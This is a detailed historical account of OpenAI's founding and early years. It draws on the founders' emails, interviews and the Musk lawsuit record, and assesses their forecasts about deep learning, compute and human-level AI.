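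Altman wrote that what happened with the first superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) would be very important, that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and that SMI would probably come from a group of very smart people with a lot of resources, likely involving American companies. He did not propose starting a laboratory, but someone with these views who ran YC might reasonably think of assembling such a group. Within about three months, he was writing to Musk about one.

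The acknowledgements give some idea of who had influenced him. He thanked seven people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who was then training speech networks at Baidu. The others included Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute Yudkowsky had founded to study the dangers of AI. He also thanked Paul Buchheit and Geoff Ralston, who were partners at YC, and Patrick Collison, who ran Stripe, where Brockman was still chief technology officer.

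### What Altman remembered later

Altman has told the story many times since, and some later versions are more confident than the posts. In Scale AI's *The Future of AI Research with Sam Altman of Open AI* (2021), he said that when he started OpenAI, the field already had the "biggest miracle needed", an algorithm that could learn. In early 2015, he had written that the field had made little progress on learning. He may have changed his mind over the following ten months, and the footnote about captions and video games suggests he was starting to. But he did not think the miracle had happened when he decided that AGI was worth worrying about.

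Altman told The Social Radars that AlexNet was a real breakthrough, made with a technology that seemed to improve with more compute, and that "we all should have taken much more notice right then". He was admitting that he had mostly missed it. He did not mention AlexNet in any of the three posts, and the results he did name, captions and Atari games, came a year or more later. If AlexNet helped to convince him, it did so slowly, through the work that followed it. In the same interview he said he was also influenced by getting deep into the argument that AGI could be very dangerous. The 2015 posts are much better evidence for this influence than for AlexNet's, since most of the first is about danger and the evidence from neural networks is in a footnote to the second.

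In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024), Altman told Garry Tan, who now runs YC, that OpenAI's core beliefs from the beginning were that deep learning worked and that it got better with scale. He compared the strength of the second belief to religion. He did not express it that strongly in anything he wrote in 2014 or early 2015, and he may have got the conviction from Sutskever, who had held it since before AlexNet. Altman says he saw a video of Sutskever, emailed him and got no answer, then went to a conference where Sutskever was speaking to meet him. He got Sutskever's attention at once by telling him that the goal was AGI.

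Altman also stresses how alone they were. In The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT's Origins, and Building AI Hardware* (2025), he says that 99% of the world thought they were crazy to go for AGI. Most AI researchers who answered surveys at the time thought human-level AI would arrive within the century, so they are unlikely to have thought the idea itself was crazy. But announcing that you were going to build it could still seem crazy, as Legg had found when he interviewed applicants to DeepMind.

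One remark to Tan seems closer to what Altman thought at the time. Altman said he wished he could claim it had been obvious that AI would work, but that YC had also tried many things that turned out badly. AI was having "a mini moment" between late 2014 and early 2016, when people were talking about Bostrom's book and DeepMind's results, and he thought it would be cool to try something.

### Brockman teaches himself deep learning

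Brockman had wanted to build AI since he was a teenager. In *My path to OpenAI*, written about a year after he left Stripe, he recalls reading Turing's 1950 paper during a gap year and starting to write a chatbot. It could talk convincingly about the weather, but he couldn't find a technique that would make it really work, so he gave up. He went to Harvard, moved to MIT, and dropped out to join Stripe, which grew from four people to 250 by the time he left.

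Brockman thought Stripe would do well without him, and getting humanity safely to human-level AI was the only problem he could imagine spending the rest of his life on. Collison asked him to talk to Altman before deciding. Within five minutes, Altman told Brockman that Brockman was ready to leave. Brockman said AI was at the top of his list but that he didn't know whether it was the right time, and Altman mentioned that YC had been thinking about starting an AI lab.

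So Brockman chose the goal first and looked at the evidence afterwards. He says he approached the field with "healthy skepticism" because he wanted to be sure things were really working. People on Hacker News, YC's discussion site, were sharing char-rnn, a short program by Karpathy that learns to write text one character at a time. Brockman could see the excitement, but it was surprisingly hard to find out what deep learning was. The only explanation he found in one introduction was that it was a new area of machine learning meant to bring the field closer to AI.

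He asked two friends who worked on AI, Amodei and Chris Olah, where to start. The most useful thing they gave him was an introductory book by the physicist Michael Nielsen. He then practised on Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning contests. In 2015 a good programmer could go from a textbook to the top of a leaderboard quickly, and he was in first place for a while in his first contest.

The people he met also persuaded him. Two of his smartest friends from college, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, now worked on AI, and he took this as a strong signal that the field was promising. This was reasonable evidence, although smart people also move into fields because other smart people are there.

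Brockman told a friend who had built Facebook's News Feed how impressive the new systems were, but the friend was unmoved. "Simple algorithms, lots of data," he said. He said people were always peddling clever new AI methods, but a big enough logistic regression worked really well. (Logistic regression turns one weighted sum into a probability, which makes it a neural network with no hidden layers.) Brockman disconnected his phone from the internet, opened Google Translate, and pointed the camera at some text. The translation appeared on the screen in place of the original. His friend admitted that simple algorithms would not do that.

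The friend's rule suited his own work. A program that ranks posts can start from informative facts, such as who wrote a post and how many people clicked on it, and a weighted sum of these can rank posts fairly well. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing until a program combines it with many others, which is what hidden layers are for. Brockman conceded that the app was not entirely deep learning, but thought what mattered was that it worked. The slogan describes deep learning better than either of them seems to have noticed. When Brockman later asked Sutskever for a definition, Sutskever called backpropagation "incredibly simple yet mysteriously effective" and said that very few lines of code could produce a massively sophisticated system.

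Brockman was persuaded by deep learning's results on specific tasks, not by evidence about general intelligence. He listed accurate image classification, good speech recognition and surprisingly realistic generated pictures, and noted that none of them had yet changed how anyone lived. He concluded that AI was "poised for impact", a claim about deep learning's usefulness, and gave no date for human-level AI. In June 2015 he planned to start an AI company within a year. Then Altman called to say that the YC project was going ahead. Brockman asked what the lab was for, and Altman said it was to build safe human-level AI. Brockman writes that he knew at that moment he had found his partner. His reason was that very few people would dare to try it explicitly, rather than any view about when AGI would arrive.

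### YC Research

The lab was to be part of a broader nonprofit laboratory, which Altman (2015) announced in *YC Research* on 7 October 2015. The nonprofit was for work that startups do badly, such as very open-ended questions, projects with a very long horizon, and technology that no single company should own. Altman gave $10 million and wrote that it would be fine if some projects took 25 years. Researchers would not have to publish a lot of minor papers to be paid well. VentureBeat reported a commitment of more than $100 million to the projects, each of which would have a principal investigator.

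Altman told Tan that the idea "was not specific to AI at that time". He had been reading about Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, the corporate laboratories that developed the transistor and much of the personal computer, and he thought running a research lab would be the coolest retirement job. His account is plausible, because he had already complained in his request for breakthrough companies that science funding was broken. By the time of the announcement, though, AI came first. He wrote that YC Research would start with a single group, which he expected to name within a month or two, and he had been discussing an AI lab with Brockman since the spring. He also promised a process for handling potentially dangerous technology, which suggests that he was not thinking mainly of YC Research's second project, a study of basic income.

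Altman later told Stratechery that OpenAI began as one of six YC research projects and one of hundreds of companies he was spending time on. Livingston also remembers it as a side project to explore AI. She was one of its donors, and Blackwell, who had helped her and Graham start YC ten years earlier, joined as a founding member.

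## The founding of OpenAI, May to December 2015

OpenAI went from an idea in an email to a public announcement in under seven months. Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public, so readers can compare what they wrote in 2015 with what they said afterwards. The founders agreed on the goal almost at once, but took until December to settle who would control the laboratory, how much money to promise and what to pay staff. None of the documents gives a date for human-level AI.

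### A "Manhattan Project for AI"

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman sent Musk an email headed "question", which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and guessed that many of the 50 or so best people would join. Under his plan, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn startup-like money if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

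Altman did not mention deep learning in the email or say how close AI was. Earlier that year he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away, so he was proposing to start competing long before he thought anyone could succeed.

His argument also doesn't address the risk that a second laboratory could make things worse by giving Google a reason to hurry, even if nobody can stop AI and Google would be a bad owner. The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent, since fear of a German bomb drove it and Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one. Altman's fear had a better basis, because Google was ahead in AI. But the only reasons he gives in his email for expecting a newcomer to behave better are that a nonprofit would own the results and that the project would support regulation.

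On 24 June Altman followed up with a five-part plan, which Field summarises in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He thought the safest future was one in which many people had their own AI, and he wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

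Altman also asked Musk to visit the team about once a month, or at least to support it publicly, to help with recruiting. Finally, he proposed holding back a letter calling for AI regulation until the laboratory was running (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). Musk answered that night, "Agree on all".

The plan was an odd way to empower individuals, because it left the hard decisions about the technology to five rich men, and most of the important decisions about general AI would be hard. When the founders named directors and donors later that year, Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were not among them.

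### The Menlo Park dinner

Brockman places the dinner about a month after his June phone call with Altman, which makes it July. Altman arranged it in Menlo Park, and the guests were Musk, Sutskever, Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and a few others. Brockman had not met Musk or Sutskever before. Musk struck him as inquisitive and a good listener, while Sutskever could always explain what current systems could and could not do.

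The guests talked about the state of the field, how far off human-level AI seemed, and what it would take to get there. Brockman does not record anyone's estimate of when it would arrive. Sutskever and Amodei knew as much as anyone about how deep learning was progressing, so a date from either of them in July 2015 would be better evidence of expectations at the time than anything they said later.

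Most of the conversation was about what kind of organisation could best ensure that AI was beneficial. By Brockman's account, they reasoned that it had to be a nonprofit, so that no other incentive competed with the mission. It also had to do leading research itself instead of commenting on other people's, and for that it needed the best researchers. They concluded that assembling such a group from nothing was "not obviously impossible", even though Google and Facebook had already hired much of the field. Altman then drove Brockman back to San Francisco, and Brockman volunteered to work on it full time.

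Altman already had a mission, a nonprofit structure and Musk's agreement a month before the July dinner, although people often tell the story of OpenAI as if it began that evening. He told Stratechery in 2025 that the dinner "gets mythologized" and that there were many dinners that year, particularly in the summer, including many with Musk. The main practical result of this one was probably Brockman's decision, since nobody else in the correspondence had offered to work on the laboratory full time. Amodei, Olah and Christiano were not among the founding members announced in December, but all three worked at OpenAI later.

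Brockman spent the following months recruiting. In 2026, he told an interviewer that an offsite meeting in Napa had produced the three-step technical plan that OpenAI has followed ever since, according to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*. That is a big claim to make from memory after a decade of so much change in the field. A draft announcement from November 2015 gives it some support. It says that the group would work towards breakthroughs in unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning, so the founders had at least chosen a direction.

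### Control, and the choice of a nonprofit

Field writes that in October Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk, and asked whether Musk could give another $30 million over five years. This is hard to reconcile with the November draft, in which all the donors together had committed just over $100 million. Altman may have meant $100 million as the total and $30 million as Musk's share. Altman hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" but did not expect money from Zuckerberg, who had his own laboratory. He also proposed that he and Musk be the first members of a safety board, a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction.

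On 20 November Altman sent a more formal proposal for "YC AI", a nonprofit registered in Delaware. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk wanted the laboratory to have YC's support but be independent of it, and not to sound like a subsidiary. He also said the structure "doesn't seem optimal", because paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He suggested that a standard C corp (an ordinary company that can have shareholders) with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

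Altman had chosen YC stock because its value would not depend on what the researchers built. A researcher who held it would have no financial reason to rush an unsafe system to market or to keep a discovery secret. But her shares would not reward her if the laboratory succeeded, and she would have a small reason to favour YC's companies, since their success would raise the value of her stock. If the laboratory had been an ordinary company, it could have given her its own shares, which would have rewarded her for its success but also tempted her to put profit ahead of safety. Musk's email is too short to show how he weighed these effects.

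His preference for a company didn't last long. In another email that month, he recommended an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a tax-exempt American charity, devoted to strong AI "distributed widely to humanity". Field dates this email only to November, but in it Musk mentions a call with Brockman, and Brockman thanked Musk for a call on 22 November. Musk therefore probably wrote it within a few days of his objection. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) quotes only the first email when it says that he questioned the nonprofit. The same post includes a 2017 message in which Brockman reports Musk's view that a nonprofit was definitely right early on. At the 2026 trial, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk about his 2015 emails on this subject.

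In 2015 the founders said they chose a nonprofit because the technology should belong to the world and nobody should have to weigh the mission against profit. They also expected the mission to attract researchers even though Google could pay them more. When Stratechery asked Altman about the choice ten years later, he gave a more mundane reason: "Because we thought we were going to be a research lab." The founders had no product or business model and planned to publish papers.

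Both explanations can be true, since a laboratory with nothing to sell gives up little by being a nonprofit. Altman overstates it slightly, because Musk wrote in his November email that the laboratory should aim to eventually earn more than it spent and add the surplus to its reserves. Altman also said they had not appreciated how expensive the computers would become. The mistake was understandable in 2015, when eight GPUs had been enough to train Sutskever's translation networks.

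### From YC AI to OpenAI

On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a link to an early draft of YC Research's announcement, *Introducing YC AI*. Brockman wanted it to appeal to researchers, and hoped the group would enter the field as a neutral party that talked about "humanity winning" rather than any one company winning. Musk asked him to say less about YC and to write more for the general public, so that they might root for the laboratory. He also asked for a longer version for recruits.

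Brockman and Altman's three best ideas for a name were Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk considered calling OpenAI 'Freeman'*. Musk thought Axon was the best of them, but it sounded too much like the oil company Exxon. He was considering Freemind, which Field says he meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

The announcement came out on 11 December, and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, republished it in full the same day. Much had changed in three weeks:

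| | Draft of November | Announcement of 11 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | YC AI | OpenAI |
| Tie to Y Combinator | The first group in YC Research | YC Research is one of the donors |
| Altman and Musk | Advisors and donors | Co-chairs and donors |
| Money committed | More than $100 million | $1 billion |
| Goal | To build beneficial AGI | To advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit |
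| Deep learning | Far ahead of older methods for images and speech, and close to it in translation | Outstanding at recognising patterns, including translation, with early hints of creativity |
| When AGI might come | Nobody knows, but many researchers hope to create it in the coming decades | Hard to predict, because AI's history has been surprising |
| Publication | Free sharing at the researchers' discretion, with an exception for safety | Strong encouragement to publish, with any patents shared |

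The scientific leadership was the same as in the draft, with Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. The other founding members were Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba. The draft had also listed Keith Adams. Both versions named Bengio as an advisor, so the laboratory had the public support of one of the three best-known deep learning researchers.

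The announcement was vaguer about the goal. Altman's June plan was to create the first general AI, and the draft said the group's long-term aim was to build it. The announcement said only that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put everyone's interests before its own. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI meant to be ready for human-level AI rather than build it. Altman was more direct when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him and Musk for *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers* (2015). Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, and Altman said he expected it would.

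Both versions present deep learning as a reason for ambition but don't base a forecast on it. According to the announcement, early researchers had expected that solving chess would show how to build human-level intelligence, but the solution was to search through a huge number of moves, which didn't help with much else. Deep learning was surprising in a different way, because the same method worked on one problem after another. The founders did not conclude that AGI was near, which was sensible, because progress in image recognition could mislead experts about what would come next, as chess had.

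Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the release's opening paragraphs on 8 December, the day OpenAI filed its incorporation papers. Musk wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract talented people and that he was not sure Brockman "totally gets that". Both drafts said that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. The version published three days later says instead that the work is difficult. It also says that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", a qualification that neither draft included.

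### The billion dollars

Musk suggested the figure of $1 billion. When he saw the draft on 22 November, he told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wrote that the commitment was real and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide".

It was always a pledge and not money in the bank. The announcement said that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, and Levy wrote that the donors would pay over a long period. Even so, they paid far less than they had promised:

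| | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned by Altman and Brockman | $100 million | OpenAI's 2024 account |
| Pledged in the announcement | $1 billion | Conn |
| Received from Musk | Less than $45 million, or $38 million | OpenAI's 2024 account; reports of the 2026 trial |
| Received from other donors | More than $90 million | OpenAI's 2024 account |

OpenAI's figures come from *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), a post it published in March 2024 while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. The $38 million figure comes from KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial. Whichever figure is used for Musk, the nonprofit received roughly $130 million, about an eighth of the pledge. At least one large donor was not on the original list. PC Gamer reports that Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, gave more than $20 million. Brockman is on the list, but he testified that he had not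 personally invested any money in OpenAI (Newsday, 2026).

$100 million was a sensible amount for the laboratory the founders had in mind in 2015. OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, more than $7 million of it on salaries and benefits, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*. At that rate, $100 million would have lasted about nine years and $1 billion about ninety. In a February 2016 email collected by Tech Emails, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. The $1 billion figure was a public signal to possible recruits and is weak evidence of how much the founders thought AGI would cost.

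### Pay and rival offers

On the morning of the announcement, Altman emailed Musk that he had just heard DeepMind was going to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day to try to kill it. DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people" at that week's NIPS conference. Altman wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had firmly said yes, and offered to phone anyone who was unsure. Altman answered that Sutskever, who was to be research director, had just given his word. The announcement was due that afternoon.

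Altman was passing on what others had told him, and no DeepMind document in the released correspondence confirms it. But Brockman gave Musk some figures in February 2016, when the two were discussing how to pay new staff:

| Researcher | Position in February 2016 | Pay or offer elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John Schulman | OpenAI founder | $250,000 a year offered by DeepMind |
| Wojciech Zaremba | OpenAI founder | About $1.25 million a year offered verbally by Facebook |
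| Andrew Tulloch | Considering OpenAI | $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Interviewing at OpenAI | $165,000 plus $600,000 in stock a year at Google |

OpenAI had first offered the founding team $175,000 each. The day after the announcement, it raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. Zaremba's salary was still less than a quarter of what Facebook had offered. Schulman's was slightly more than DeepMind's offer, though he thought he could easily have got DeepMind to raise it to $300,000.

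The founding team also received YC stock, which had survived Musk's objection. Each person got 0.25% of YC, or could take an annual bonus instead. Brockman treated 0.12% as equal to a $125,000 bonus, after reducing its value by 20% for each of the eight years before anyone could sell it:

$125,000 / 0.8⁸ ≈ $745,000

By the same calculation, 0.25% would be worth about $1.55 million after eight years. Brockman admitted that YC was hard to value. If his estimate was roughly right, the stock made up some but not all of the difference from what the big companies paid.

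The researchers' willingness to accept lower pay is good evidence that they cared about the mission or wanted to work with one another. It is little evidence of when they expected AGI, because someone who thought it was forty years away might also take a pay cut to work with Sutskever. The flat pay did not last. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to "go higher", because without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016 and Goodfellow more than $800,000, according to a tax filing reported in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018).

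### The first dispute over openness

Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil" who wanted to misuse it. Musk said they had debated the question quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise hold a few bad actors in check. He thought the real danger was a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

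Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist who blogs as Scott Alexander published a long objection, *Should AI Be Open?*, on Slate Star Codex. He thought Levy and Altman were both wrong to focus on who would use a superhuman AI, when Bostrom's argument was that perhaps nobody could control one. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and get far enough ahead to test carefully. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that lead disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and skip the tests.

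Simple probability shows why this is worrying. Suppose that each group able to build a dangerous system has a chance p of running it without enough testing, and that n groups decide independently. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one careless group is 5% with one group, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. Openness increases n, the number of groups. Altman's reply to Levy was in effect that the other 49 groups could restrain the careless one. That might work if their systems are about as capable as the careless group's and they can control them. Alexander agreed that openness made most sense if AI progressed slowly and stayed easy to control. But in a "hard takeoff", where a system went from a cow's intelligence to far beyond a human's in a month, one careless group could be enough, since nobody else would have time to respond.

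He looked to evolution for evidence of a hard takeoff, as GiveWell had. Getting from cows to early humans with spears took about twenty million years, and getting from there to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. He inferred that the last stretch to human intelligence might need more neurons rather than new ideas. This is suggestive, but evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of the gain since the spear came from culture and accumulated knowledge. Since 2015, AI systems have improved over years rather than in a single month.

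Alexander also underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He argued that competitors had caught up with Microsoft despite its monopoly, that software is easy to copy, and that governments break up companies that grow too powerful. These arguments are not very reassuring if one company's AI can do most intellectual work better than people, including the work of its competitors and regulators. But he was right that the founders had not explained why concentrated power was the bigger risk, and that publishing is hard to undo.

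On 2 January 2016, someone whose name the court redacted sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Within an hour Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely right in the short term and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

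The main text of OpenAI's March 2024 post quotes this exchange to show that Musk never expected the laboratory to give away AGI, but it leaves out the words about recruitment. Those words show that Sutskever valued openness partly as a way to hire people who wanted to publish. A recruit who had read the interview with Levy would have expected the openness to be more permanent.

Sutskever's position was not a change of mind by the founders as a group. In June Altman had expected continuing discussions about what to open-source, in October he had proposed the second key, and the November draft had included an exception for safety. The promise in the Levy interview was unusual in having no qualification. The plan to become less open later also answers part of Alexander's objection, because the methods OpenAI could publish in 2016 were nowhere near dangerous in the way he feared. But the plan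 depends on the laboratory recognising when to become less open, and a hard takeoff would give the least warning.

By March 2016 Brockman was ready to say some of this publicly. A fact checker from *Wired* had sent him questions, and he showed Musk a draft answer in which he wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk replied that the answer sounded good.

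## How the founders' expectations fared, 2016 to 2026

On 19 February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Musk emailed Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts". It did not sound very hard to him, and he thought linking many deep networks together was probably at least part of the answer. He also wrote that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind", apparently meaning AGI, might not be above 50% in two to three years but would probably be above 10%.

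Sutskever answered the same morning, in one of the emails that OpenAI published in 2024. He wrote that, besides concepts, researchers needed progress on unsupervised learning, transferring knowledge between tasks, and lifelong learning, and that they were "doing pretty badly with language". He thought nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". Computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. He wrote that good ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of computers were well worth having but mattered less.

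DeepMind did not have AGI by 2019, but that does not clearly make a forecast of between 10% and 50% wrong. The forecast was still extreme compared with the 2016 survey, in which researchers gave, on average, a 10% chance that anyone would build human-level AI within nine years. Sutskever knew much more about AI than Musk and was more cautious, but he changed his mind about computers within eighteen months.

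### AlphaGo and Dota

Less than three weeks after this exchange, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. It won every game but the fourth, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Hassabis says in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the victory came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible.

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so no program can search through them all. AlphaGo first learned from human experts' games which moves were plausible. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. During a match, it looked ahead only along the most promising moves.

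OpenAI took up self-play with Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five in which players see only part of the map. Its researchers began with a simpler one-on-one version. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that self-play was "magical", because an opponent of equal skill always provides the right level of difficulty, and the program has to keep improving to win. He saw self-play as a way to get "something out of nothing" and a key path to AGI, because simple rules can lead to very complex strategies.

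OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how quickly the program improved. In early June it beat a tester who was better than only about 15% of players. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional who was better than 99.99% of players. Between 7 and 11 August it beat several of the world's best professionals, including Sumail, the top player of the one-on-one game, who called the program unbeatable.

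OpenAI let visitors to a tournament play more than 1,000 games against its Dota program, and they found three kinds of trick that beat it. One was to lead a growing crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the program's tower fell. In self-play, a program practises only against strategies its own copies come up with, and none of the copies had tried this. A program trained this way also learns only what the game contains. It can't learn mathematics from Dota, for example, so reaching AGI through self-play depended on someone building a far richer simulated world.

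### Why Sutskever came to think hardware was the limit

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a memo titled "The business of building AGI". He still thought several key ideas were missing, such as how to build a curious system or one that could cope with unfamiliar situations. But he now expected researchers to find them if they had fast enough computers.

Sutskever began with the belief that a problem must be hard if smart people have failed at it for a long time, an argument Brooks would soon use against imminent AGI. Sutskever replied that neural networks, one of the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been right all along and had only lacked modern hardware. He suggested that all past failures might have had the same cause. He compared computers to particle accelerators, saying that physics is more than building accelerators but that cleverness cannot make up for one that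 is too small.

He then claimed that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from networks that took 7 to 10 days to train. He put this down to human psychology. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep all the details in their heads and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they simply use a bigger network. AlexNet had taken five to six days, and Sutskever's own translation networks about ten. With the time fixed, the size of an experiment depends on the other terms in this product:

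calculation per experiment = number of chips × speed of each chip × training time × efficiency

For years, having more GPUs had hardly mattered, because nobody could make many of them work together on one network. Google could run more experiments than a university, but not much larger ones. Then Facebook trained an ImageNet network on 256 GPUs at nearly 256 times the speed of one, so ten days on the cluster could do the work of about seven years on a single GPU. In June Sutskever had told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times as large as before.

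Sutskever was right about large clusters, but the rule of 7 to 10 days of training was weaker. Researchers choose networks that they can train in about a week, so most results, good or bad, will come from networks of that size. Later large language models trained for weeks or months. Their developers could wait that long because they had learned to predict a large network's error from the errors of small ones, much as Amodei's group at Baidu had predicted the benefit of more speech data.

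The memo also forecast that deep learning hardware would become ten times as fast every year for four to five years, or at least 10,000 times as fast in total. Chips improved far more slowly. Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2022 was roughly ten times as fast as the one from 2017. Companies got most of the extra compute by buying many more chips, which made AI much more expensive than Sutskever expected.

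### From a nonprofit to a capped profit

OpenAI had 600 GPUs in July 2017, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. They would cost up to $12 million, more than OpenAI had spent in its entire first year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that.

Donations were unlikely to keep up. On 21 July Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI become a for-profit AI research and hardware company in 2018, and later a government project. On 11 August the Dota program beat the professional player Dendi on stage, and that night Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

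The negotiations failed over control. Musk wanted more than half of the shares, initial control of the company, and the post of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever his intentions at the time. In the same email they told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive. Musk ended the talks within minutes. He later proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company, and left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year.

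In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Musk was right that OpenAI needed billions, but he underestimated its ability to raise them without him.

### Language models

OpenAI eventually spent most of this money on a kind of AI that barely appears in the founders' early plans. On 12 June 2017, the day Sutskever praised self-play to Musk, eight Google researchers posted a paper that introduced the transformer, a neural network built around attention. Sutskever's translation networks of 2014 read one word at a time, so they could not process the tenth word until they had processed the ninth. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once.

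For each word, the transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query stands for what the word needs to know from other words, and the key for what it can offer them. To update word i, the network scores every word j that it may look at:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

Here d is the length of each list, and the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. The softmax function, which AlexNet used to choose among categories, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The new description of word i is the weighted average of the words' values. The scores in a layer don't depend on one another, so a GPU can calculate them at the same time. Transformers therefore made good use of the big clusters that Sutskever wanted.

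OpenAI used transformers to predict the next word of ordinary text. An early sign that this might work came in 2017, when it trained an older kind of network to predict the next character of product reviews and one unit came to track whether a review was favourable. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman counts this "sentiment neuron" among three foundational results of 2017, along with its work on the game Dota and a method for training a system on people's preferences.

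In their emails from the time, the founders gave language much less weight. Sutskever's June update mentions it only in describing simulated agents that were learning to develop their own language, and the legible parts of his July memo do not mention the sentiment neuron. In January 2018 Brockman still named self-play as the credible path, and said Dota and AlphaGo had validated it. That December Altman told Musk first about Dota and robot hands, then said OpenAI was making fast progress on language. He hoped to have short stories and a good dialogue program within a year.

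In November 2015 the founders planned to work on unsupervised learning, which includes predicting text, so their general direction was right. But they didn't foresee that text would matter so much more than games and robots. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 400 times as many as the translation networks of 2014. OpenAI then used people's preferences to train a model of this kind to give helpful answers, and released ChatGPT in 2022.

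Work on self-play still proved useful, however. A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, just as it can check who won a game, so a language model can learn from its own attempts. Hassabis writes that Google's latest Gemini models use some of the techniques developed for AlphaGo.

### The forecasts of July 2017

The memo is the best record of what one of OpenAI's founders expected, because most of its forecasts have dates:

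| Forecast | Due | Right when due? | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial examples completely solved | End of August 2017 | No | Still unsolved |
| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | No | Still unsolved |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | No | Achieved in May 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | No | Achieved in summer 2026 |
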